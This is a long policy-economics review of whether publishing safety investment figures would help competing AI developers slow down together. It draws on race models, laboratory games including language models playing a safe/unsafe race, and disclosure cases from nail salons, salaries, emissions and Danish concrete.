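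Aggregate disclosure can hide the gap between the top two competitors only if it leaves out individual figures. Suppose five teams choose safety levels of 0.28, 0.27, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The leader can infer from the average of 0.17 that it is ahead of most teams, but not whether anyone is close. It can see from a list without names that the next level is 0.27. With five teams, that difference of 0.01 in safety corresponds to 0.046 in capability, and a leader that learned this would lower its safety to 0.05. A full list of unnamed choices helped groups recover in the experiments by Brandts and Cooper because people could see that others were trying, but the same kind of list could start a race to the bottom when competitors are close.

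Firms that expected rivals to read their figures this way would stop following the old rule. A rival cuts safety most when it thinks the two firms are level, so a firm benefits from appearing either too far ahead to catch or too far behind to matter. It might spend more or less on safety to create one of these impressions. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure to future research, so their results do not show whether such a race would be more or less dangerous.

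A high safety figure is also ambiguous. In the simple race between firms A and B, which had equal resources, a firm that spent more on safety was slower. In the race with private capabilities, the team with the higher safety level also performs better, because it is capable enough to achieve both. A doubled safety budget could therefore mean that a rival has slowed down or that it has pulled far ahead. The rival could resolve the ambiguity by publishing its total budget too, but that would reveal its capability.

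## Does faster news about rivals help firms slow down together?

In the one-shot race models, each competitor chooses its safety level once and cannot react to what others do later. In a longer race, a firm can stop or slow down in the hope that its rival will notice and follow. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examined this possibility in two 2026 papers, in which a firm learns about its rival's speed or capability. Firms do not choose their safety investment in either paper, so the results apply to published safety figures only where those figures reveal that a rival has slowed down.

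### When each firm sees the other stop

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that each improve their technology at the same constant speed until they irreversibly stop. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Development can cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk depends only on the frontier, which is the capability of the leading firm, and disappears once both firms have stopped.

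A firm that continues a little longer raises its future profits by some percentage but also runs some risk of disaster. It gains by continuing as long as the percentage increase in profits is higher than the probability of disaster. Rivalry makes that increase larger, because a firm that moves ahead also takes business from its rival.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the final frontier lies between two bounds. The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. The upper bound is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival was about to stop too.

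One of their examples shows how far apart the bounds can be. Two firms with capabilities *x* and *y* compete for shares of a market, and the first firm's profit is proportional to

e^(β*x*) × e^(γ*x*)/(e^(γ*x*) + e^(γ*y*)).

The first factor is the value of better technology, and the rest is the firm's market share. When γ is 0, the firms split the market evenly whatever they do. When γ is 1, a one-unit lead gives a firm 73 per cent of the market. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster arrives, is λ₀e^(κ*x*) when the frontier is at *x*. Let β = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2.

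When the firms are level, a little more capability raises a firm's profit at the rate β + γ/2. The upper bound is where the hazard reaches that rate, at

log((β + γ/2)/λ₀)/κ.

The lower bound is where the hazard reaches β + γ/(e^(γ*x*) + 1), the rate for a firm whose rival is still at zero. Adding up the hazard along the way gives the last column of the table.

| | Frontier when development ends | Hazard at that point | Chance of a disaster by then |
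|---|---|---|---|
| No rivalry (γ = 0), both bounds | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Rivalry (γ = 1), lower bound | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Rivalry (γ = 1), upper bound | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

Even with γ at 1, two firms that could commit to stopping at the same time would choose to stop at 1.0, because neither gains market share when both advance together. At a discount rate of 0.1, each would earn about 45 per cent more by stopping at 1.0 than at 3.5. But if one firm stopped at 1.0, the other would carry on to about 2.3 and take most of the market, even if it learned of the stop promptly.

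Seeing a rival stop is useful only near the upper bound. At 3.5, the hazard is so high that a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and follow, so neither has a reason to go further. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh compute for these values, the firms know in advance which of them should stop first, and both continue to 3.5. Perfect information about stopping prevents an endless race, but the firms still go much further than they would jointly prefer.

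The gap between the bounds depends on how firms compete. In another example from the paper, where better technology lowers a firm's production costs, the bounds are 0.51 and 0.59.

### News that arrives late

If news of a stop arrives only after a delay, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps developing, and the rival's work can still cause a disaster. A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still developing or has stopped and the news has not yet arrived.

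Fudenberg and Koh study this problem for a technology that is already too dangerous to develop further. If the firms could see each other, both would stop immediately. In their numerical example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *a* = 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at rate *b* = 0.25, the hazard is constant at λ = 1 and the discount rate is *r* = 0.1. If time is measured in years, this hazard implies a 63 per cent chance of a disaster in the first year of a race.

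The table gives the value of each course of action as a multiple of current yearly profit. Racing forever is worth 1.18, whatever the delay.

| Average delay before a firm learns of a stop | Stopping first | Continuing until news arrives of a rival that has already stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| 1 year | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 1 month | 9.06 | 9.60 |
| None | 10 | 10 |

With an average delay of more than 15 years, stopping first is worth less than racing. If each firm expects the other to race until it receives news, both race forever, and a disaster is certain. This endless race is an equilibrium, although another one remains in which both firms stop at once. In this example, the endless race ceases to be an equilibrium when news arrives at a rate faster than

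*ra*/(λ − *a* + *b*),

which is one-fifteenth per year here.

The formula implies that firms can tolerate slower news when the technology is more dangerous. A higher hazard lowers the value of an endless race more than the value of stopping, because a firm that stops faces the hazard only until its rival finds out. Impatience shortens the longest tolerable delay, which would fall from 15 years to 18 months if *r* were 1 instead of 0.1.

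Once news is fast enough to rule out an endless race, each firm would rather stop second. With a one-year delay, the firm that stops first gets 4.68, while its rival gets 6.88 by continuing until it learns that the first firm has stopped. Each may therefore wait for the other to stop, which game theorists call a war of attrition.

Faster news shortens this standoff. With a one-month delay, stopping second is worth only 0.54 more than stopping first, while each firm loses roughly 7 for every year that both keep racing. Holding out is therefore worthwhile only if a firm expects its rival to stop within about four weeks. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if news is fast enough, and profits and the hazard meet certain conditions, the frontier passes the upper bound by at most an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

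### A rival that might never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival is rational and will stop when it learns that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm might instead be a type that never stops, whatever it learns, perhaps because the people who run it see no danger. In this model, trust is the probability that a firm's rival is rational.

Rational firms can stop in two ways. One can stop first and hope that the other follows when it hears the news, or both can stop on a date that each expects the other to keep, without waiting for proof. The second way is less risky if the rival is rational, but each firm is tempted to continue past the date until it confirms that the other has stopped.

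These two ways of stopping divide trust into three zones. When trust is low, neither way works and every equilibrium is an endless race. When trust is in the middle zone, rational firms can stop on a common date, but neither is willing to stop first, so an endless race is also an equilibrium. When trust is high, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival is likely enough to hold out. The chance that two rational firms race forever is then at most

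(cut-off odds/actual odds)²,

where the odds are the probability that a rival is rational divided by the probability that it is not, and the cut-off is where the high zone begins.

Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also weakens an agreement to stop on a common date, because each firm loses less by waiting for confirmation that the other has stopped. The table shows the results for the same numerical example if each firm thinks there is an 8 per cent chance (odds of 0.09) that its rival is rational.

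| Average delay | Stop on the common date | Let the date pass and wait for confirmation | Stop first, without a common date | Race forever | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 | Rational firms may stop together or race |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | Every equilibrium is an endless race |
| 1 month | 1.51 | 1.87 | 1.43 | 1.18 | Stopping first is better than racing |

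With a four-year delay in news about its rival, a firm does best to stop on the common date. With a one-year delay, each firm would rather wait for confirmation that the other has stopped, so neither stops on that date. Stopping first is still worth less than racing, and becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about seven months. Shortening the delay from four years to one therefore eliminates early stopping, and shortening it below seven months only partly restores it. With a one-month delay, two rational firms could still have up to a 38 per cent chance of racing forever.

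Faster news causes this harm only within a narrow range of trust, from about 7 to 12 per cent with these payoffs. At higher levels of trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the common date fails. Below about 5 per cent, even instant news cannot end the race. If an 8 per cent estimate is accurate, the chance that both firms are rational is less than 1 per cent, so the race would usually continue whatever their reporting arrangements.

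The result matters more if firms underestimate each other. Fudenberg and Koh leave out this case by assuming that trust is accurate. Suppose that both firms are rational, but each thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that the other is. With a one-year delay, they race. Evidence that raised their trust above 11 per cent would move them into the high zone without any faster news. If it raised their trust to 50 per cent, the chance of an endless race would be at most 1.5 per cent. The evidence would have to concern how a rival would respond to a stop, since its current development spending would not distinguish a rational firm that is waiting for the other to stop from one that will never stop.

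### Pacing instead of stopping

A permanent stop is an extreme form of restraint, and the model also assumes that technology becomes harmless once development ends. If existing technology remained dangerous, firms would have a reason to stop only if further development increased the hazard. A high but constant hazard would give them no reason to stop, because stopping would not reduce it.

The two economists' second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, models technology that stays dangerous and firms that can slow down, pause and resume. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which could represent progress in safety research or in public institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* below 1. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, the hazard is positive and may rise with the gap.

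Racing means always developing at full speed. Under pacing, firms that are level with each other and with the threshold advance together at speed *g*, which carries no risk. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses its best response, which can mean waiting for the other firm. Two level firms that are slightly above the threshold pause until safety catches up, but if they are too far above it, they race, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth while the danger continued.

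Whether these strategies are equilibria depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give a race starting at the threshold its actual value. The paper compares it with two cut-offs, (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) and (1 − *g*)*a*, where *a* and *b* again measure how strongly a firm's profit depends on its own progress and on its rival's. The cut-offs separate three regions, shown below for *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.

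| | Safety advances at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5) | Safety advances at nine-tenths (*g* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Racing is an equilibrium, permanent pacing is not | Effective hazard below 0.5 | Below 0.1 |
| Both are equilibria | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Pacing is an equilibrium, racing is not | Above 1 | Above 0.2 |

In the low region, a race is worth more to each firm than pacing, and a firm can guarantee itself at least the value of a race by racing, whatever its rival promises. In the high region, the danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

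The middle region resembles the coordination game. With *g* at 0.5, an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.40 times current profit to each firm, and racing is worth 0.34. But a firm that slows down against a rival committed to racing gives up its lead for only a brief period of safety. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down in this situation gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing immediately.

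Firms can sustain pacing in this region by threatening to race forever if any firm stops pacing. The threat is credible because a firm's best response to a rival that races is to race too. It works only if each firm discovers that a rival is racing soon enough for its response to matter.

Faster safety progress (a higher *g*) lowers both cut-offs. At an effective hazard of 0.4, racing is the only equilibrium when *g* is 0.5, but it is not an equilibrium when *g* is 0.9. If safety investment raised *g*, it would therefore make restraint easier to sustain as well as reducing risk directly. The model doesn't include the decision to invest in safety, and each firm might leave the spending to the other because safety would then be a public good.

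### Why hidden internal models make pacing harder

AI companies often have internal models more capable than those they have released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this as a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. Rivals see a model's capability only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to earn profits and create risk.

A firm can use the lag to race in secret while its rival continues to pace. If the lag is *L*, the firm is (1 − *g*)*L* ahead by the time its rival finds out. From then on both race at full speed, so the lead never shrinks. A longer lag makes this betrayal more profitable.

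The effect again depends on the danger. The paper's formula gives the longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing, assuming the values above and a constant hazard *h* whenever the frontier is above the threshold.

| Hazard, *h* | Longest lag that sustains pacing | As a share of the average time until disaster in a race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 55% |
| 1 or more | Any | Any |

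At a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 0.61, the betrayer gains a lead of 0.30, which makes its profits about 36 per cent higher than if its rival had kept up. That just offsets the greater risk of disaster and the growth it loses when its rival responds. If the hazard is below 0.5, firms can't sustain pacing however short the lag, so revealing internal capabilities sooner would not help. If the hazard is 1 or more, they can sustain it even if they learn of a departure very late, because racing secretly would not benefit them.

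A short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. At every lag, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race, so two firms with excellent information about each other could still race because each expects the other to.

The model probably understates the danger of hidden capability. It assumes that a secret internal AI system creates no risk until it is deployed, but AI companies increasingly use internal systems to build their successors. Amodei gave this as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. A delay in news about rivals could therefore hide growing danger as well as a rival's growing lead.

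Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag by revealing capabilities before deployment. In his September essay, Amodei called such evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to pace, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. They would have access similar to an employee's and could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. However, the mechanism in the model requires rivals to learn what the evaluators find, so a confidential report to the company or a regulator would leave the lag between competitors unchanged.

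### How much depends on truthful signals

Both papers model two firms that know how dangerous each level of technology is, and any news a firm gets about its rival is true. In *Racing to Ruin*, news that a rival has stopped may arrive late but is never false. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm observes its rival's deployed capability exactly.

A real signal can be very different from the one in the theoretical model. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next AI model by postponing pretraining, the main stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or would see the new one. The post's writer still believed that some part of the schedule had moved, because Anthropic had also mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where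 a false statement carries legal risk.

Even a real delay doesn't necessarily slow a company much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that in his group's forecasting model, a six-week delay in pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. He thought this was a slight underestimate. A rival that mistook Anthropic's announcement for a six-week pause in all research, and matched it, would slow itself far more than Anthropic had.

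Disagreement about the danger would also weaken the threats and responses in both models. A firm that believes the hazard is in the low region expects to gain by racing even if it knows its rival is pacing. The firms could then have accurate, immediate information about each other's speed and still fail to slow down together.

### An annual figure for the whole industry

An annual report on safety investment would inform rivals of changes slowly. A change made on a random day comes, on average, six months before the end of the year, so if the report takes another six months to compile, the average delay is one year. With that delay, every equilibrium in the example with 8 per cent trust is an endless race. In the example without doubts about rationality, a one-year delay is short enough to rule out an endless race. Neither example uses payoffs estimated from real companies, so we can't use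 them to determine which case applies to a given industry.

A fixed reporting date also lets firms predict how long they can act unseen. A firm that starts racing on the first day of the reporting year knows that rivals relying on the report will not find out for 18 months. If that is longer than the tolerable lag, the report cannot sustain pacing. Spot checks during the year would give firms less time to build a secret lead.

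An average hides individual decisions, so a firm waiting for proof that a rival has stopped would not find it there. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for the upper bound extends to more than two firms if firms can see each rival stop. Because the model treats all rivals alike, a prompt count of the firms still developing would give firms enough information near that bound, even without names.

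An average of safety investment would be even harder to use, because a firm with a growing budget can spend more on safety while speeding up. Rivals that took the higher figure as a sign of restraint would slow down at the wrong time.

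## What happened when competitors could see each other's conduct?

People and firms that could see what their rivals did became more cooperative in some settings and less cooperative in others. The result depended largely on which facts they saw and whether they would gain by acting alike. The evidence, none of which concerns safety budgets, comes from laboratory games and from industries where a regulator or a company gave firms figures about their competitors.

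### Showing choices and showing earnings

*Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (Fiala and Suetens, 2017) combined 71 studies of linear public goods games (5,565 participants) and 18 studies of oligopoly games (1,339 participants). In an oligopoly game, a few players act as firms that set prices or quantities, and cooperating means colluding to keep profits high. In every experiment, fixed groups of at least three people played repeatedly without talking to one another. The experiments differed in what players learned after each round, which could include the group's total, each member's choice or each member's earnings.

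In the public goods games, players contributed about 40 per cent of their money on average. After allowing for group size and the return on contributions, Fiala and Suetens found that groups contributed about 6 percentage points more if they saw each member's choice, and about 12 points less if they saw each member's earnings. Without the few games with unusually high returns, showing earnings reduced contributions by about 18 points.

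Showing players each other's earnings reduced contributions, even though players could have worked out the earnings from the choices. In the earlier example, five firms can each put 10 into a pool, which is tripled and split equally among all five. If four contribute and one does not, each contributor ends up with 24 and the fifth firm with 34. The fifth firm therefore ranks last in a list of contributions but first in a list of earnings.

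Fiala and Suetens suggest that players may copy the highest earner, think more about money or become discouraged when they see how unequal the outcome is. They could not distinguish between these explanations. Showing earnings made no difference in the first round, before players had seen any results, so the effect seems to come from experience. A report that listed safety budgets next to revenue or market share might have the same effect, by showing that the firm spending least on safety is doing best. Leaving out revenue and market share would help only if rivals could not already see who was winning.

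Announcing the group's total, the laboratory counterpart of aggregate disclosure, had no clear effect on contributions. The estimate is a fall of 1.6 points, with a margin of error from a fall of about 9 to a rise of about 6. The experiments are also a weak test of aggregate disclosure, because in 87 per cent of the treatments players saw their own earnings and could calculate the total from them even when it was not announced. In the example, the firm that kept its 10 and ended with 34 could work out that it had received 24 from the pool, and therefore that the others had contributed 40.

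In the oligopoly games, showing each member's earnings reduced collusion, and showing each member's choice tended to increase it. Showing the total also seemed to increase collusion. That result disappeared when Fiala and Suetens removed the studies designed to test feedback, and it reversed in one version of the analysis.

These estimates mostly compare different experiments, which may also differ in other ways. The ban on communication also matters. Fiala and Suetens cite an oligopoly experiment by Gomez-Martinez and colleagues in which players could talk and agree to collude, and showing earnings led to more collusion. Competitors may use a published figure differently when they can discuss it than when they can only react to it.

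### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online, paired them and had each run a company racing the other's to develop a technology. Unlike in a public goods game, a player could win by getting ahead. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 more in that round, whatever the other player chose. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one.

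The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players shared it. The winner, or both players in a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version. The payoffs imply the following expected earnings for a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

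| Maximum risk | Each player, if both always choose Safe | Each player, if both always choose Unsafe | A player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At the two higher levels of risk, two players do far better if both always choose Safe than if both always choose Unsafe. But a single Unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who always chooses Safe, and it adds little risk. Each player therefore has a strong reason to choose Unsafe at least once to get ahead, and the other has a reason to respond.

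Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and the results supported neither. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but the difference was negligible. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, to predict their choices in the race, but found no significant link. Players did choose Unsafe more often in the 10 per cent version, which the researchers added later.

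Fernández Domingos and Han then explored what did predict behaviour, using 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The most consistent predictor was the rival's previous choice. In their full model, when a player had last chosen Safe and the gap between the players was average, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.61). This would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 per cent.

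Some of this association may come from lasting differences between pairs. If both players in a pair tend to choose Unsafe, each will often do so after the other has, even if neither is reacting to the other. The researchers had preregistered a type of analysis that gives each pair its own baseline. In this type of analysis, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and is just short of statistical significance.

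The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one version of the model and not significant in another. It also disappeared when the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe. In that case, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

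The experiment can't show what disclosure does, because every player always saw the rival's previous choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk, so there were no pairs without this information to compare against. If the association does reflect players reacting to their rivals' choices, players are less likely to choose Unsafe after seeing a Safe choice than after seeing an Unsafe one, so seeing a rival's conduct can spread caution as well as recklessness. Publishing conduct would then tend to reinforce whatever was already common. The players also risked only their own earnings, whereas in the race models a reckless competitor endangers everyone.

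### The same race played by language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to between 73 and 83 per cent for three Gemini models, with two Claude models at 22 and 33 per cent.

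The AI models also differed in how much their choices depended on the rival's. Pham and colleagues built a statistical model for each kind of player and measured how much it relied on each piece of information to predict the next choice. The rival's previous choice accounted for 48 per cent of that reliance for people, 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54 per cent of the time, almost as often as people did. Two groups of competitors can therefore choose Unsafe about equally often on average and still respond very differently to news about each other.

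These results are better evidence about particular models and prompts than about firms. Telling a model that its company was run by a risk-taker rather than a cautious executive raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also tested a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on its understanding of the game. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules but only 17 per cent of those about expected payoffs. As the number of players rose from three to five, two GPT models did not become steadily more or less cautious, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

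### Salons that did not know their rivals' prices

Evidence from real firms mostly concerns prices and pay. Kim (2020), in *The Value of Competitor Information*, ran a field experiment with the review site Yelp on 3,218 businesses offering nail services in American cities. Yelp's representatives visited every business and, at a randomly chosen group, also showed the owner or manager how the business's price for a regular manicure compared with those of its nine nearest competitors.

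Before seeing the prices, 46 per cent of the salons in this group could not name their main competitors, and 58 per cent could not say what those competitors charged. They could have learned all nine prices in less than nine minutes of phone calls. The person who answered for a salon often set its prices, unlike an employee who answers a survey for a large company, so the people setting prices probably did lack this information.

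In the following months, salons that had seen the prices were 3 percentage points more likely than the others to change their own, an increase of about a sixth over the others' rate of 17 per cent. Salons that had charged less than their nearest competitor tended to raise their prices, and those that had charged more tended to lower them. On average, prices rose by 2.3 per cent, or about 30 cents.

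The information led some salons to compete harder. Calls, page views and requests for directions on Yelp rose by about 15 per cent among salons that had seen the prices. Most of the increase came from those that had been charging too much for their quality. These measures do not show whether profits rose, and some of the new customers may have come from rivals.

Kim traced the salons' ignorance partly to inattention. In a follow-up experiment, managers were more likely to sign up for free information about competitors if they first had to assess how much they already knew. Technology companies watch one another much more closely than nail salons do. But if salons can overlook a price in a nearby shop window, a large company could overlook a rival's safety budget, which is hard to observe.

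### A median salary with no names attached

The closest match to aggregate disclosure comes from the labour market. American law limits what employers can tell one another about pay, but allows them to use aggregate figures from a third party. Cullen, Li and Perez-Truglia (2022), in *What's My Employee Worth?*, studied 586 firms that gained access to an online tool from the country's largest payroll company. A firm could look up a job title and see statistics such as the median salary, without learning which employer paid what.

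Before firms had the tool, new employees' salaries in the jobs that firms later looked up differed from the median by an average of 19.8 per cent. Afterwards, the average gap was 14.9 per cent, a quarter smaller. Firms that had paid less than the median raised their offers, and firms that had paid more reduced theirs. The gap did not change for jobs that the same firms did not look up, or at 1,419 similar firms without access to the tool.

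Cullen and colleagues estimate that average pay changed by −0.2 or +1.7 per cent, depending on the comparison group, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. But in low-skill jobs, average pay rose by 5 to 7 per cent, and new employees seemed more likely to stay for a year. Employers there apparently competed harder for workers once they knew the going rate. The firms did not get access at random, but the payroll company's sales staff approached them in what the company described as an arbitrary order, and the gap narrowed only after access began.

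If firms responded to a safety figure in the same way, the choice between a mean and a median could matter a great deal. Suppose that eight of ten equally large firms spend 2 per cent of their budgets on safety and the other two spend 20 per cent, and that each firm moves a quarter of the way towards whichever figure is published. If a report gives the mean, 5.6 per cent, the low spenders rise to 2.9 per cent, the high spenders fall to 16.4, and the average stays the same. If it gives the median, 2 per cent, the low spenders stay where they are and the high spenders fall to 15.5 per cent, so publishing an accurate, anonymous figure reduces average safety spending by a sixth, to 4.7 per cent.

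### Emissions reports that lowered the average

Salons and employers mostly became more alike. American factories and power plants also became more alike when their greenhouse gas emissions were made public, but their average emissions fell too. In *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, Tomar (2023) studied a federal programme that in its first year covered more than 6,200 facilities, which produced about half of the country's emissions. The facilities had to start measuring in 2010, but the government did not publish the figures until January 2012, so Tomar could examine measurement and publication separately.

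He compared the American facilities with Canadian ones, which had published their emissions since 2004. After publication, American emissions fell by 7.9 per cent relative to the Canadian trend. Differences between facilities in the same industry shrank by 20 to 31 per cent. Firms' capital spending rose, and they did not cut emissions simply by producing less or moving production abroad, which suggests that they invested in cleaner equipment.

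Tomar found no significant fall in emissions while facilities were measuring and reporting them to the regulator but the public could not yet see the data. This test is less certain than the main comparison because he had to estimate pre-programme emissions. If he is right, confidential reporting to a regulator may change little by itself.

SMU's *Emissions Disclosures by U.S. Manufacturers Shows Reductions* (2020) reports that Tomar found facilities were comparing themselves with better-performing peers, although he had expected direct pressure from investors, environmental groups and regulators to drive the reductions. A facility's emissions relative to its peers' in the published data predicted how much it later cut. More recent data that were not yet public did not predict the cuts, so the facilities were probably reacting to the publication itself. Firms that often looked up their peers'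 financial reports also made larger cuts.

The published figures were unusually detailed, listing emissions by facility and often by individual boiler or furnace. A manager could therefore see which competitors polluted less and something about how they did it. With only an industry average, managers could have seen where they stood but not what to change. Facilities adopted processes more like those of their cleaner peers, and emissions fell most where peers' processes had initially varied the most.

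Facilities also had a reason to look better than their peers. The reductions were larger in states whose senators favoured climate action, which suggests that firms feared future legislation. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from customers, investors or the general public. Disclosure might have had less effect if nobody had expected new laws.

The facilities certified their own figures. The regulator could fine violators up to $37,500 a day but had taken no enforcement action under the programme. Some of the 7.9 per cent could therefore reflect more favourable reporting, but the rise in capital spending is evidence that at least part of it was real.

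### How publishing prices made concrete dearer

In all these cases, firms could have been responding to information without trying to coordinate. The Danish concrete market was different. Concrete starts to harden in the lorry within about two hours, so a plant rarely delivers more than 20 miles away, and a builder typically has fewer than five plants to choose from. In each region, the two largest producers posted almost identical list prices, but firms gave individual customers confidential discounts, often of more than a quarter.

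In October 1993, the Danish competition authority decided to publish the actual prices charged by 18 ready-mixed concrete plants. Every quarter, with a delay of about three months, it published each named firm's list price, its average price after discounts and the average of its five lowest prices. The authority hoped that builders would shop around and force prices down. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that prices instead rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, while inflation was 1 to 2 per cent. Firms in the same area also began to charge similar prices. The authority stopped publishing in 1996.

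Albaek and colleagues conclude that publication weakened price competition. Producers earn more if they all charge high prices, but each can then win customers with a secret discount. If rivals soon find out about the discount and match it, the discounter gains little. The figures the authority published let each producer check whether its rivals were keeping their prices up, and collusion depends on that kind of monitoring.

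The regional pattern fits this explanation. Prices rose most around Aarhus, where the published figures covered almost all the local competitors. They rose much less in Copenhagen, where the figures covered only half the plants, and in northern Jutland, where plants were so far apart that they hardly competed.

The recovery in construction at the time probably does not explain the price rise. Output in 1994 was still below its 1991 level, and in 1987 the industry had produced over 50 per cent more than in 1994 while using only about 41 per cent of its capacity. Input costs probably do not explain it either, since wages were flat and cement became cheaper. The average price of all Danish concrete also rose much less than the prices of the two published grades. The case is strong evidence but not an experiment, because the authority did not leave out a random group of producers for comparison,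 and the data cover only seven quarters.

### Which of these cases resemble safety investment?

If competitors used published figures to keep one another's safety investment high, they would be acting like a cartel, but one that benefits the public instead of raising prices at its customers' expense. The four industries differ in how closely the firms' joint interest matched the public's.

| | What firms saw | Change in the average | What firms would jointly prefer | What the public would prefer |
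|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nail salons | Prices at the nine nearest rivals | Up 2.3% | Higher prices | Lower prices |
| New employees' pay | The median for a job | No clear change | Lower pay | Higher pay, at least for workers |
| Greenhouse gases | Each facility's emissions | Down 7.9% | To avoid costly cuts, unless these forestall legislation | Lower emissions |
| Danish concrete | Each firm's prices after discounts | Up 15–20% | Higher prices | Lower prices |
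| Safety investment in a race | Unknown | Unknown | More safety | More safety |

The concrete market is the best guide to what could happen if safety investment is a prisoner's dilemma. Concrete firms would prefer that no one offered discounts, and firms in a technology race would prefer that no one skimped on safety, but each firm gains by doing so unnoticed. Learning a rival's plans cannot change a firm's choice if the game is played only once, but the threat of retaliation can if the game is repeated.

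In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each firm gets 3 a year when both invest. A firm that secretly cuts its investment gets 4 a year until its rival finds out, and 1 a year once the rival cuts too. It gains 1 a year at first and loses 2 a year afterwards. If the firm values each year's payoff at 80 per cent of the previous year's, the cut is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for five years or more. An annual report that named each firm would expose it long before then. An industry average might never expose it, because one firm's cut barely changes the average. The Danish authority published figures for each named firm, so producers could tell which rival to respond to.

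A firm that punishes a rival by cutting its own safety investment makes an accident more likely for everyone, whereas concrete producers that punish each other by cutting prices benefit their customers. The public is better off only if the threat of such cuts to safety is convincing enough that firms rarely carry it out.

The emissions case is closer to safety in another way, since most of the harm from pollution falls on people outside the firm. It is also the only one of the four cases in which publication led firms to do more of what the public wanted at their own expense. But a plant that installs a cleaner furnace does not risk losing its whole market to a dirtier competitor, as a company that delays a product for safety tests might. Another difference is that safety investment is an effort rather than a result. A plant that copies a cleaner process emits less, but a company that copies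 a rival's safety budget may not reduce the danger as much as the rival does.

The salary evidence is the closest in form to publishing average safety spending, because employers saw only an aggregate figure. It suggests that an industry average would make safety budgets more alike without necessarily raising them. Budgets might rise if firms wanted to invest as much as their rivals and had underestimated how much those rivals spent. Employers had no similar reason to raise pay to match one another, beyond what they needed to attract staff.

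Firms in these industries were not racing towards a finish. A concrete producer that lost customers to a secret discount in one quarter could respond in the next, and the same few firms expected to compete for years. In a technology race, a firm may hope to win before its rivals can respond. If the race has a 30 per cent chance of ending each year, with no payoffs afterwards, the firm in the example values each year's payoff at only 56 per cent of the previous year's. A hidden cut then becomes worthwhile after two years instead of five, even without counting any advantage it gives the firm in the race.

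## What would published safety figures have to contain to be believed and used?

A firm can hide a cut to its safety budget by labelling other work as safety. Published figures will expose the cut only if all firms count safety investment in the same way and someone checks the count. Even accurate figures may not show rivals which firm made the cut.

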